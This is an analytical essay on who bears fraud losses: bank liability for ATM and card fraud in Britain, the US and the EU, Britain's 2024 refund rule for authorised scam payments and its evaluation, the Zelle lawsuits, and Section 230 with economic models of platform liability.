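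American banks spent money on cameras. A camera at the machine can show who made a particular withdrawal, which is the evidence a bank needs if it must prove its case against one customer. A security module supports only a general claim that the system is sound. The British approach was also unreliable as a legal defence. When lawyers for people accused of theft demanded the bank's security manuals and audit reports, the banks tended to back down, and the defendants in two such cases, in Plymouth and Great Yarmouth, went free.

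British bankers also predicted that automatic refunds would bring an avalanche of false claims. Anderson cites an estimate that such claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, though many American banks were tiny and a large one would have lost more.

### Did liability cause the difference?

The story has since become a claim that British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud because the law protected them. That explanation came some years after the research. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls that in 2000 he was still puzzled that American banks spent less, when the economist Hal Varian suggested to him that British banks had grown careless because they did not pay for fraud.

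The original papers don't contain the figures that this claim needs. They compare the two countries on one type of device, not on total security budgets, and they give no comparable fraud rates. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* says the business impact of cash machine losses is hard to quantify, partly because British banks kept no central record of complaints. It also says that American liability rules promoted cryptology, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that American banks lagged in buying cryptographic hardware. Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* nevertheless cites *Why Cryptosystems Fail* for the statement that British banks had higher fraud losses per head.

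The countries also differed in other ways. The United States had thousands of banks, many of them small, and in 1993 Anderson himself attributed the missing modules to banks finding them too expensive or too hard to install, or waiting for IBM to sell one. His British evidence came largely from lawsuits, which draw in the worst cases. The American rule also did not guarantee low fraud later. Anderson reported that by 2012 the United States had 47% of the world's card fraud on 27% of the volume. He attributed this partly to competition, since a customer whose bank declines a suspicious payment may use another card.

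Evidence from Norway gives some support to his account of why banks bought the equipment. Norwegian banks spent millions on smartcards and then refused to refund withdrawals made with stolen ones. In one dispute, a thief withdrew 18,000 kroner with a card that should have allowed at most 11,000. The bank quietly returned the extra 7,000 and still maintained that its system was sound.

Moore's newer figures come from complaints to the FBI in 2023. Americans reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which they usually don't. But people who get a refund have little reason to complain to the FBI. Moore's figures include only $174 million of card and cheque fraud, while the Federal Reserve put card fraud alone at more than $7 billion in 2016. The two groups also contain different crimes, and fake investment schemes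 might cost more than stolen cards whatever the rule on who pays.

The comparison is decent evidence that liability shaped how banks treated complaints and what sort of proof they paid for, because bankers' behaviour in disputes shows this directly. It is weak evidence that liability affected total security spending, and hardly any evidence that it affected the amount of fraud.

### Chip and PIN

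British banks and shops introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2005 and made them mandatory in 2006, according to *Chip & PIN 5 years on* (Murdoch, 2010). Shoppers now typed a PIN instead of signing. The cards were meant to reduce fraud, but they also changed who paid for it. Banks charged a disputed purchase to the merchant if a shopper had signed for it, and to the customer if someone had entered the PIN. The American liability shift of 2015, by contrast, moved losses between banks and merchants and did not affect cardholders' refunds.

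Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues write in *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010) that banks routinely told cardholders they must have been negligent, because the chip was read and a PIN was used. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks, sometimes accepted this reasoning. The researchers then showed at a live shop terminal that a thief could pay with a stolen card without knowing its PIN, while the terminal accepted the PIN as correct. Customers who had insisted that nobody could have learned their PIN might well have been right. The flaw did not affect cash machines, where the bank checks the PIN itself, but Bond, Choudary and colleagues later reported in *Chip and Skim* a different weakness that could affect both cash machines and shop terminals.

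None of this shows how often criminals used such methods. Anderson wrote in 2012 that nobody had yet exploited the missing-PIN flaw on any scale, and a thief can also learn a PIN by looking over someone's shoulder. But a customer whose PIN was seen that way has not necessarily been negligent, which also weakens the banks' argument. The records could not settle such cases either way. Murdoch and Anderson argued in a 2014 paper that the chip card system does not produce adequate evidence for resolving disputes (abstract in Schneier's *Dispute Resolution Systems for Security Protocols*).

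The banks had also been buying cheap terminals. Anderson reported in *Failures on fraud* (2008) that he and two colleagues had found the most popular British PIN terminals trivially easy to tamper with, although Visa had certified one of them as secure. A bank that gave its merchants cheap terminals kept the savings, but the cards that criminals copied on them belonged mostly to other banks' customers. Total fraud losses on British cards, cheques and online accounts fell from £563 million in 2004 to £491 million in 2006, then rose to £704 million in 2008. Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell, but other kinds grew, probably because criminals moved to payments that the chip did not protect.

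### The EU rule: refund first, argue afterwards

The European Union's first Payment Services Directive, of 2007, took effect in Britain in November 2009. It required the bank to prove that a disputed payment had been properly authenticated. It also said that a record of the card's use was not necessarily enough to prove that the customer had authorised the payment or been grossly negligent, which directly addressed the banks' argument that the customer's PIN had been used. Anderson thought in 2012 that the directive had changed national practice very little. A second directive, in 2015, cut the customer's ordinary share of the loss from €150 to €50 and set a deadline for refunds, but a grossly negligent customer still had to bear the whole loss. Banks could therefore still refuse refunds by alleging gross negligence, and the customer had to sue.

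The EU Court of Justice ruled against that practice on 15 October 2026, in a case known by the invented name Tukowiecka. A customer of a Polish bank was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she typed her login details, and the thief used them to transfer about €700. She told the bank the next day. The bank refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent with her login details.

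According to *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. It may refuse only if it reasonably suspects that the customer committed the fraud, and it must report its grounds to the national authority. After refunding, the bank may claim the money back, but it must prove the gross negligence. The Court reasoned that customers would otherwise bear the cost and inconvenience of bringing proceedings themselves.

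The judgment changes who has to go to court, but a customer whom a court finds grossly negligent still bears the loss in the end. Many victims would not sue over €700, and many banks won't either, so a good number of careless customers will probably keep refunds the bank could legally recover. Banks will pay for more of this fraud than before, which gives them more reason to stop it. EU law is still harsher on careless customers than the American rule.

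The judgment interprets the 2015 directive, which the EU's new Payment Services Regulation is to replace. British courts no longer have to follow the Court, but they may take the ruling into account, and Britain kept the directive's refund rule in its own regulations. The ruling covers only unauthorised payments, so if the supposed buyer had persuaded the Polish customer to send the €700 herself, the bank would not have owed her a refund under this rule.

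## Transfers the customer was tricked into approving: Britain's refund rule and Zelle

An authorised scam payment is one that the account holder approved because a fraudster deceived them. Suppose two customers each get a call from someone posing as their bank's fraud department. The first reads out a security code, which the caller uses to empty her account. The second moves her savings herself to an account the caller says is safe. Under the American and European refund rules, only the first payment is unauthorised, so the bank owes a refund only to the first customer, even though the lie and the loss are the same.

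Who bears the loss depends on who ordered the payment. Legislators wrote those rules for stolen cards and passwords, where the bank acts on an instruction that did not come from its customer. A scam victim logs in, passes every security check and confirms the payment, so the bank has done what its customer asked.

English judge-made law did not help these victims either. In 2018 Fiona Philipp and her husband, who believed they were helping investigators protect their savings, sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that Barclays had no duty to question a clear instruction from its customer, and that regulators and Parliament should decide whether banks must refund such victims.

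By then the losses were large. Faster Payments, the system people in Britain use for most online and mobile transfers between bank accounts, started in 2008. It works almost instantly, so a victim rarely has time to change her mind. Until 2020 the banks also checked only the account number and sort code, not the payee's name.

### The voluntary code

The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint to the regulator in 2016, and in May 2019 many of the big banks signed a voluntary code. They promised to refund scam victims unless an exception applied, such as the customer ignoring a warning. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), firms in the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to scams in 2023. Excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, firms outside the code refunded 17%.

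The code did not cover customers of firms that had not signed it. Under the code, the receiving firm, which held the account the fraudster used to collect the money, also paid almost nothing. In 2023 Parliament required the Payment Systems Regulator to make refunds compulsory, and the rule took effect on 7 October 2024.

### The rule of October 2024

The victim claims from her own bank or payment firm, which normally has five business days to refund her. It can pause this deadline to ask for information, but it must decide within 35 business days. The firm that received the money then pays half of the refund.

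The refund is capped at £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100. Someone who loses £600 could get £500, with each firm paying £250. The regulator had first proposed a cap of £415,000 and cut it a few weeks before the rule took effect. Frontier Economics counted only 108 refundable claims above £85,000 in the first year. The higher cap would have returned £4.9 million more to victims that year, compared with the £30 million a year the regulator had predicted. Large investment scams take a long time to surface, so the number of such claims may grow.

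A firm can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent in one of four ways:

- She ignored a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam.
- She did not report the scam promptly, or reported it more than 13 months after the last payment.
- She did not answer the firm's reasonable questions about the claim.
- She would not report the scam to the police or let the firm do so.

Only the first of these concerns what the customer did before the money left her account. The exception and the excess do not apply if a vulnerability, such as an illness, made it much harder for her to protect herself.

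The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay someone else's British account through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. It does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, disputes with a genuine trader over bad goods, or transfers between a customer's own accounts (unless a fraudster controlled the receiving account). The Philipps would still have no claim under it because their money went abroad.

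The equal split also changed the incentives of banks that already refunded their own customers in full. Such a bank used to save the whole loss each time it stopped a customer from paying a fraudster, and now it saves only half. In the worked example of the bank and its detection system, the system was worth buying before the rule and only breaks even under it. But the same bank now also pays half of what fraudsters collect through accounts it provides, known as mule accounts, which used to cost it almost nothing. The receiving firm is well placed to spot these accounts because it can see strangers' money arriving and leaving again within minutes. Firms that had never refunded victims faced new costs on both the payments they sent and the payments they received.

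### What firms built

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate the rule. It collected monthly data from 23 firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments, received 15 survey responses, and held 25 interviews with payment firms, consumer groups and others.

Most firms said they had improved the software that looks for signs of a scam in both outgoing and incoming payments. Many had added warnings for particular kinds of scam, or specialist staff who telephone the customer, because victims under a fraudster's influence often dismiss on-screen messages. One bank added an indicator to its app that shows whether the bank is really calling. Together with new detection rules, this cut reports of bank impersonation scams by more than 70%.

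Firms outside the old code made bigger changes than those in it. The chief executive of one led a review that produced new machine-learning models, a way to hold suspicious payments and closer checks on incoming money. The firm called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment" and said its losses were about 50% below forecast. Firms in the code mostly said the rule sped up work they had already planned, except on mule accounts, where they too faced a new cost. One said that without the rule they "wouldn't have been introducing major change on the mule side" at that point.

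These are the firms' own accounts of their motives, and they also mentioned customer trust and more sophisticated fraudsters. But a second policy, which relied on publicity alone, had much less effect than making firms pay. Since October 2023 the regulator has published figures showing how much scam money each large bank sends and receives and how much it refunds. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but few gave them as a reason to invest, and Frontier Economics found no clear sign that the worst performers lost more customers.

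### How far scams fell

Frontier Economics dated each scam by the day the victim paid, because a claim made after October 2024 can be about a much earlier scam. To make the periods comparable, it counted only scams reported within six months, which make up about 80% of losses. It compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025, and excluded the months between, when firms were already preparing. It also adjusted for the summer peak in scam losses.

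On this measure, scam losses fell by about 21%, or £6.1 million a month (£73 million a year). Other choices of the preparation period gave estimates from £5.5 million to £7.0 million a month. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a drop in payments does not explain the result.

The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and then rose to 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from low-value scams, especially fake sales of goods. Some firms also said that fraudsters had begun asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one, to avoid setting off the new alarms.

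By contrast, UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reports that scam losses rose 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, and it includes business and international payments. Frontier Economics attributes the difference to delayed reporting. It says victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 concern scams that predate the rule.

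That explanation is correct but incomplete. Even without investment scams, UK Finance's total was 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier, and Frontier's own data, sorted by claim date, showed a 20% rise. Both sets of figures could be correct, because romance scams also surface late and scams picked up again in mid-2025. Firms supplied their data in December 2025, before scams from that summer had had six months to come to light, which may exaggerate the fall a little. The estimated 21% fall is reasonable for the first year as a whole, but it is much less certain that losses were still lower at the end of that year.

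### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison, and it does not claim to have isolated the rule's effect. Also in October 2024, more firms had to start checking payees' names, and a new law let firms hold suspicious payments for longer.

The best evidence that the rule caused the improvement is that the firms with the worst records improved most. Before the rule, some firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as others, relative to the payments they handled. The five with the worst records on incoming scams cut their rates by between 52% and 94%. The five with the best records cut theirs by 23% at most, and some did not improve at all. On outgoing scams, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while results at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. The firms with the most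 scams had the most to pay under the new rule, so one would expect this pattern if the cost of refunds was the reason they improved.

Other causes could have produced the same pattern. A firm that happened to have a terrible 2023 would probably have improved anyway, and a firm with weak controls has easy improvements left to make. Name checks and longer holds may also have helped the weakest firms most. Still, the interviews, the large falls at the firms with the most to lose and the weak response to published rankings together are good evidence that the rule led firms to build more protection, and fair evidence that it reduced scams. Nobody can say how much of the £73 million is due to the rule.

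### Why the refund rate is 65%, 88% or 97%

Firms refunded 54% of scam losses before the rule and 65% after it. The share rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had signed up to the old code, and from 16% to 35% at the others. But the Payment Systems Regulator (2025) reported on the rule's first anniversary that victims had got back 88% of the money they claimed.

The 65% is a share of all confirmed scam losses, including many that the rule doesn't cover, while the 88% is a share of claims that the firm has already accepted as at least partly refundable. Suppose a firm's customers lose £1 million to scams, £250,000 of it through cryptocurrency exchanges. The firm accepts the other £750,000 and, after excesses and other deductions, pays out £660,000. That is 88% of the claims it accepted and 66% of what its customers lost. In July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator added a third figure, 97% for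 claims within the rule's scope, without explaining how it calculated it. The 65% is the best guide to what victims as a whole got back, and the only one of the three that can be compared with earlier years.

Rates at individual firms ran from 21% to 94%. Some of that spread comes from poor record-keeping, and some from customers' habits, since a firm whose customers buy a lot of cryptocurrency will have more losses outside the rule. The rest comes from decisions that the rule leaves to firms:

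| Decision | How firms differed |
|---|---|
| Refusing for lack of caution | Most larger firms did so in under 1% of claims or never; one firm refused 28% by value |
| Treating the claim as a trade dispute | From 2% or less of claims by value to 20% |
| Treating the customer as vulnerable | From 2% to 38% of claims |
| Charging the excess | 93% of claims at firms outside the old code, 53% at firms in it |

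A consumer group described two cases with nearly the same facts. One bank paid within five days, and the other refused. The regulator has promised to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms apply the rule more consistently.

Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) gives total refunds of £316 million, still 88% of the money in accepted claims, and a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Firms paid £249.6 million of the total in the latest twelve months, which leaves only about £66 million for the first six. Some of that growth was inevitable, because the rule covers only payments made since October 2024 and scams that unfold slowly have only recently begun to fall under it. The dashboard can't show whether scams are increasing, because it counts claims when firms close them.

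### Careless customers and false claims

Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds had made customers careless, though many firms had predicted they would. The regulator has repeated this finding, but the tests behind it were fairly weak. Firms refused only about 3% of claims for lack of caution, but nobody recorded the equivalent figure before October 2024, and some firms said they hardly ever use this exception because gross negligence is so hard to establish. The share of claims from people who had claimed before rose after the rule took effect, but no faster than it had been rising already.

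Low awareness is probably the better argument that the refund rule hasn't made customers careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and only about half of victims tried to get their money back. People can hardly take more risks because of a protection they haven't heard of. This argument will weaken as the rule becomes better known. Among people who had already been refunded, 53% were confident of getting a refund in future, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. Firms expected carelessness to appear first in small online purchases, and scams of that kind have grown. But that may be because banks find them hardest to detect, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

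Some customers also falsely claim to have been scammed. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. Suspected cases at 18 firms rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the whole increase came from a handful of firms outside the old code. One firm complained that it has so little time to investigate that a customer's first false claim is very likely to succeed.

### Where the fraud went

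Losses to scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, were steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million a year by 2025 as firms tightened checks on payments within Britain. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already rising before the rule, and Frontier's main estimate includes many of them. Scams between two accounts at the same firm, also outside the rule, rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, mostly for small sums. Losses to unauthorised fraud, such as stolen cards, hardly changed.

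Fraudsters probably moved some of their business abroad in response to the rule. How much they moved decides whether the policy has paid for itself so far:

| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scam losses | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention, claims handling and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit on measured figures** | **+17 to +29** |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
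| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

The table excludes the extra refunds, worth £39 million a year to victims, because they move money from firms to customers without saving any. Firms' total refund bill stayed the same because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is positive, because scams would probably have grown without the rule as more people paid online and fraudsters began using AI. That is plausible, but the size of the growth is a guess. The calculation also attributes the entire measured fall to the rule, which the evidence doesn't establish, and leaves out the distress that prevented scams would have caused. On the available figures, the policy roughly broke even financially in its first year, and victims bore less of the loss.

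### The banks' objection

UK Finance and The Payments Association complain that only banks refund victims, although most scams begin online or through phone calls and texts. The regulator's figures largely support the claim about where scams begin, with 69% of cases but only 30% of losses starting on online platforms. A bank sees the scam only at the end, when the victim may have trusted the fraudster for months and will lie to the bank's staff to get the payment through. Frontier's interviewees described calls lasting hours that failed to change a customer's mind.

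This is a good argument for making other companies pay a share, but not for exempting banks, because the firms that held the most mule accounts were able to stop a large part of the fraud once it cost them money. The regulator's managing director, David Geale, has also called for a "step-change" from technology and telephone companies.

### Zelle

Zelle lets customers of American banks send money within minutes to anyone whose phone number or email address is registered with the network. Early Warning Services, which seven large banks own, launched it in 2017. Regulation E requires the bank to refund a Zelle payment that a thief makes, and in 2021 the CFPB confirmed that this applies even if the thief tricked the customer into giving him her login code. The regulation does not require a refund if the customer sent the money herself.

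Banks mostly refunded only what that rule required. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reported in 2022 that three banks had repaid customers in only about a tenth of the cases where the customer was tricked into paying through Zelle. British firms outside the voluntary code, which also had no duty to refund, returned 17% of losses a year later.

On 30 June 2023 Zelle's members began refunding victims of certain impostor scams, although the law had not changed. In these scams the fraudster pretends to be a bank, a government agency or a company the customer already uses. Early Warning did not publish the detailed criteria, so victims cannot easily check whether they qualify, and the banks can narrow the criteria again. The change also leaves out people who pay for goods that never arrive. In Britain such purchase scams made up 55% of scam cases in April 2023, though only 23% of losses. If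 American scams are similar, most victims still get nothing.

In December 2024 the CFPB sued Early Warning and three of its owners, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. It alleged that the three banks' customers had lost more than $870 million since 2017 because the banks rushed Zelle out without proper safeguards and handled complaints badly. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, after the change of administration, and cannot bring the same claims again.

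New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning that August, accusing the company of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. In July 2026 a state judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Pape's *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (2026) and Law360's *New York AG's Zelle Fraud Suit May Proceed, Judge Rules*. The state has not yet had to prove its facts, but the ruling means its claims could succeed if it does. The judge noted that Zelle had kept earning fees on fraudulent payments while advertising itself as safe and backed by banks, according to *纽约法官拒Zelle驳回欺诈诉讼 七大银行被追责* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Early Warning plans to appeal, and says that fraud on Zelle is very rare and that the case is political.

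The state alleges that Early Warning had proposals for basic protections in 2019 but adopted them only in 2023, under pressure from the CFPB and Congress. If that is true, the network went without known safeguards for four years while customers bore the losses from most scams. Banks sometimes add protections even when they aren't liable. In March 2025, the month the CFPB dropped its case, JPMorgan Chase changed its terms so that it could block Zelle payments that started from contact on social media, though no law required it to refund customers for those scams. It said nearly half of its customers' reported Zelle and wire scams began on social media.

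Vigna (2026), in *$1 billion may just become the cost of online banking*, raises the possibility that online fraud is too big for even the largest American banks to fight. Britain's worst-performing firms cut their fraud by around half or more in two years, which is evidence against the more pessimistic version of that view, although the national total fell by much less. The two countries' banks can't be compared directly, because American banks don't publish scam losses and refunds firm by firm as the large British ones do.

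A victory for New York could bring money for past victims and better safeguards on Zelle, but it would not give future victims a right to a refund. That would require amending the Electronic Fund Transfer Act or Regulation E. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024 would have covered payments that fraudsters trick customers into making and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks, much as Britain does, but it did not pass. As of late 2026, an American who sends a scammer money through Zelle depends on her bank's policy for a refund.

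## Section 230 and the safety work of online platforms

In the United States, banks must refund most unauthorised payments, but online platforms owe almost nothing for the harm their users do. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms intermediary immunity, which protects a service from legal claims over what its users post or do. A woman libelled by an anonymous user of a social network can sue that user, if she can find him, but she can't sue the network.

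### Two defamation cases

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to two rulings from New York. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a newsletter on one of CompuServe's online forums had called a rival a "start-up scam", and the rival sued CompuServe. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, even if somebody else wrote it, but a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. The judge decided that CompuServe was more like a library or bookshop, because it had no editorial control over the newsletter, and ruled in its favour.

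In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), a brokerage firm sued over an anonymous post on Prodigy's "Money Talk" board that called it a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The firm's founder and its president later went to prison for fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service. It had rules on content, software that screened messages for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete posts. The judge held that this made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore liable.

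Together the rulings made moderation a legal risk, because a service that deleted some bad posts became responsible for those it missed, while one that checked nothing was protected. The Stratton Oakmont judge thought that customers might still reward Prodigy for its moderation policy. Spier and Van Loo (2025) note in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that the only scholarship he cited for this was a law student's essay.

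### What Congress wrote

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 to remove that risk. One provision bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. A platform is therefore protected whether it leaves a post up or takes it down. It remains liable for content it creates itself, and lawyers now dispute whether that includes what a chatbot writes. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply to platforms in full.

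The main motive for Section 230 was to protect children. Members of Congress wanted services to filter out pornography, and the Stratton Oakmont ruling penalised services that tried. Another part of the same Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997 as a violation of free speech. Section 230 left filtering to companies and parents. Its preamble also refers to preserving the internet's "vibrant and competitive free market", because the industry was young and members feared that lawsuits would stunt it. Spier and Van Loo complain that nobody had done any economic research to support this fear. They add that technology companies lobbied for immunity and no strong industry opposed them.

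### Zeran: no liability even after a warning

A bookshop can be liable if it keeps selling a book after learning that it is libellous. Section 230 didn't specify whether a platform could likewise be liable if it left a post up after someone warned it.

Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online settled the point. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, somebody posted an advert on America Online for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, telling buyers to phone "Ken" at Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advert, received abusive calls, including death threats, at a peak of about one every two minutes. He couldn't easily change the number because he ran his business from it. America Online removed the first advert after he complained, but more appeared, and he sued the company for reacting too slowly.

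A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1997. The judges reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the first part of Section 230 protected distributors too. They also worried that if a complaint created liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and deleting the post would always be the safer choice. Anybody who disliked a post could then get rid of it by complaining. A service might also stop looking for bad material, because finding it would count as a warning.

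Other courts followed this broad reading. Spier and Van Loo cite civil cases in which judges protected a dating site where a fake profile of an actress brought strangers to her home, and another site that carried adverts for the sex trafficking of children.

### The case for the shield

The reasoning in Zeran is still the best argument for immunity. Suppose a post earns a platform two cents, and a lawyer would need an hour, at $200, to check whether it is libellous. If the platform becomes liable after a complaint, it will delete the post without checking, even if every word is true. The loss falls mostly on the writer and the readers, because the platform gives up only two cents.

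Defenders add that lawsuits can ruin a platform even if it would win them. Techdirt's *section 230*, a collection of posts from a technology site that strongly supports the law, quotes a federal judge's warning about "death by ten thousand duck-bites". On this view, immunity is valuable mainly because it ends cases early. A new forum with five staff, unlike Meta, can't pay for years of litigation, so it may delete anything controversial or never open.

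Platforms also have reasons to police themselves, which *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) surveys. A marketplace that wants buyers to come back will remove unsafe fakes. A video site for families will moderate what it shows because viewers and advertisers both demand it. Banning a tiny minority of users whose hate speech drives the others away is profitable if moderation is cheap enough. Reviews and generous returns policies, such as the 100 days that the clothing site Zalando allows, help buyers avoid bad sellers. As with Shavell's restaurants, liability isn't needed if buyers can see all the risks and nobody else gets hurt.

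### Where self-policing falls short

Lefouili and Madio's survey also describes when these incentives fail. A platform has little reason to protect people it can't earn money from, so it will do too little for non-users harmed by hate speech on its site. A small extremist network mostly harms non-users, whereas a huge marketplace full of counterfeits has more reason to act because it mostly harms brands that also sell there.

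Some buyers knowingly choose illegal goods, such as cheap imitations of branded shoes, and are happy with them, and the marketplace earns its commission. If most of a platform's revenue comes from imitations, it won't remove them. Low-quality sellers can also be profitable for the platform because buyers then have to search longer, which softens competition among the other sellers. And people can't easily leave a dominant social network, because their friends would have to leave too.

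Self-policing can also be too strict. A platform controls who may sell on it, and it may try to limit competition among its sellers by setting stricter standards than society would want.

The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected hosts that didn't know about illegal content, but had no equivalent of Section 230's protection for voluntary moderation. Lefouili and Madio report the criticism that a platform could therefore lose its protection by searching for illegal content and finding it, a problem that recalls Stratton Oakmont. The EU added a clause on voluntary moderation in its Digital Services Act of 2022.

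### How much liability? Hua and Spier's model

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2023) worked out how much a platform should pay when some of the firms using it are harmful. The numbers below illustrate their model and are invented to fit its assumptions.

A social network sells advertising. Four in five of its advertisers are honest and the rest are harmful. An honest advertiser gains $20 from each contact with a user, and one contact in ten costs the user $100. A harmful advertiser gains $40 per contact, and half of its contacts cost the user $100. Each contact with an honest advertiser is therefore worth $10 to society ($20 less $10 of expected harm), while each contact with a harmful one costs society $10 ($40 less $50). Users join free and can't avoid the adverts. The network can't tell at first which advertisers are harmful, but the more it spends on screening, the more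 of them it catches.

Suppose the harmful advertisers are judgment-proof, so their victims collect nothing from them. The network charges $20 per contact, the most that honest advertisers will pay, and harmful ones pay it too. With no liability, the network earns $20 from every harmful contact, so it spends nothing on screening, which is too little. If it must cover the user's whole loss, each harmful contact brings in $20 and costs it $50 on average, so it will spend up to $30 to prevent one. Society gains only $10 from preventing it, so the network now screens too much. Liability of $60 for each $100 loss gives the right incentive. A harmful contact then brings in $20 and costs the network $30 on average, so preventing it is worth $10 to the network, the same as to society.

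The gap between $30 and $10 is the harmful advertiser's $20 profit, which the model counts as a benefit to society. Counting it is reasonable for a careless manufacturer with a real product, but hardly for a swindler. If the swindler's profit doesn't count, preventing the contact is worth $30 and full liability is exactly right. The warning about excessive screening therefore hardly applies to outright fraud, such as the scam advertising on Meta's networks.

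The answer changes if victims can collect something from the advertisers. Suppose they can collect $55 of each $100 loss. A harmful advertiser then expects to pay victims $27.50 per contact, so it will pay the network at most $12.50, while an honest one will pay up to $14.50. The network could now drive out the harmful advertisers by charging $14.50. But it would lose a fifth of its customers and earn an average of $11.60 per original advertiser, compared with $12.50 if it charged the lower price and kept them all. Some liability for the network would make the higher price more profitable.

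| What the advertiser pays per $100 loss | What the network does with no liability | Network's liability that corrects this |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Charges $20, keeps harmful advertisers, doesn't screen | $60 |
| $55 | Charges $12.50, keeps harmful advertisers | Between $9 and $45 |
| $60 | Charges $14, and harmful advertisers leave | None needed |

Hua and Spier then relax their assumptions. If people can choose whether to join but can't see how well the network screens, a right to compensation works like a rebate and attracts users. The best level of liability therefore rises, which is their answer to the fear that liability would shrink the internet. Competition between networks doesn't change the result in the first row of the table, because users can't tell which network screens better.

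The model also allows for mistakes. A network that sometimes removes honest advertisers loses their fees, so it screens less, and the best level of liability can be higher than it would be without these mistakes. This result, which seems to contradict the argument about over-removal, follows from the assumption that users get no benefit from contact with an honest firm, so a wrongful removal does not harm them. That may be fair for adverts, but it is a poor description of a forum, where people come to read each other's posts.

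The best level of liability is lower for marketplaces such as Amazon. Buyers who expect some products to be dangerous pay less for all of them, which reduces what the marketplace can charge its sellers. With the figures above, if efficient screening would catch half of the harmful sellers, the marketplace should pay about $44 per $100 loss instead of $60. If sellers can pay more than half of each loss, the marketplace has enough reason to price out the harmful ones even if it has no liability. These results assume that buyers judge the average risk correctly. If buyers are unaware of the risk, Hua and Spier treat them like the users who can't avoid adverts.

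### From the model to the courtroom

Spier and Van Loo extend the analysis to speech. Their leading example is GirlsDoPorn, a studio that lied to young women to get them to appear in explicit videos and then put the videos on Pornhub. Women wrote to Pornhub to explain the deception and ask it to remove the videos, but it left them up. A court awarded 22 women $12.8 million, but the studio had moved money offshore and went bankrupt.

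Spier and Van Loo think a court should consider whether the wrongdoer can pay, whether the victims used the platform and understood the risk, and whether the platform could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost. The women couldn't collect in full from the studio or protect themselves by staying off Pornhub, and Pornhub could have deleted the videos when they asked. By this test, Pornhub should pay what the studio can't. It might have to pay more than that, because there may have been 400 victims and most never sued.

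They would usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability for extreme material, such as child pornography, that gets through despite reasonable care. They would judge what a platform could have done without considering what it did in the past. Cubby and Stratton Oakmont made the mistake of considering past conduct, which rewarded inaction.

The proposed remedy for over-removal is to reduce the damages. Suppose a post is worth $15 to its readers and does $40 of harm to somebody else. If the platform earns $10 from the post, the total benefit is $25 and the platform should remove it. If the platform earns $30, the total benefit is $45 and it should keep the post. A platform that owes the full $40 removes the post in both cases. If it owes only $25, the harm minus the readers' benefit, it removes the post in the first case and keeps it in the second.

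The arithmetic is right, but courts could hardly apply it. Nobody knows what a post is worth to its readers, and a judge would have to reduce a libel victim's damages because many people enjoyed the libel. Spier and Van Loo's other suggestions are more practical. Where the harm is hard to detect, a platform could become liable only after a warning. Platforms could also be required to give users notice and an appeal before removing them. The first suggestion brings back the problem that worried the Zeran court, and the second would partly solve it.

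### Amazon's marketplace

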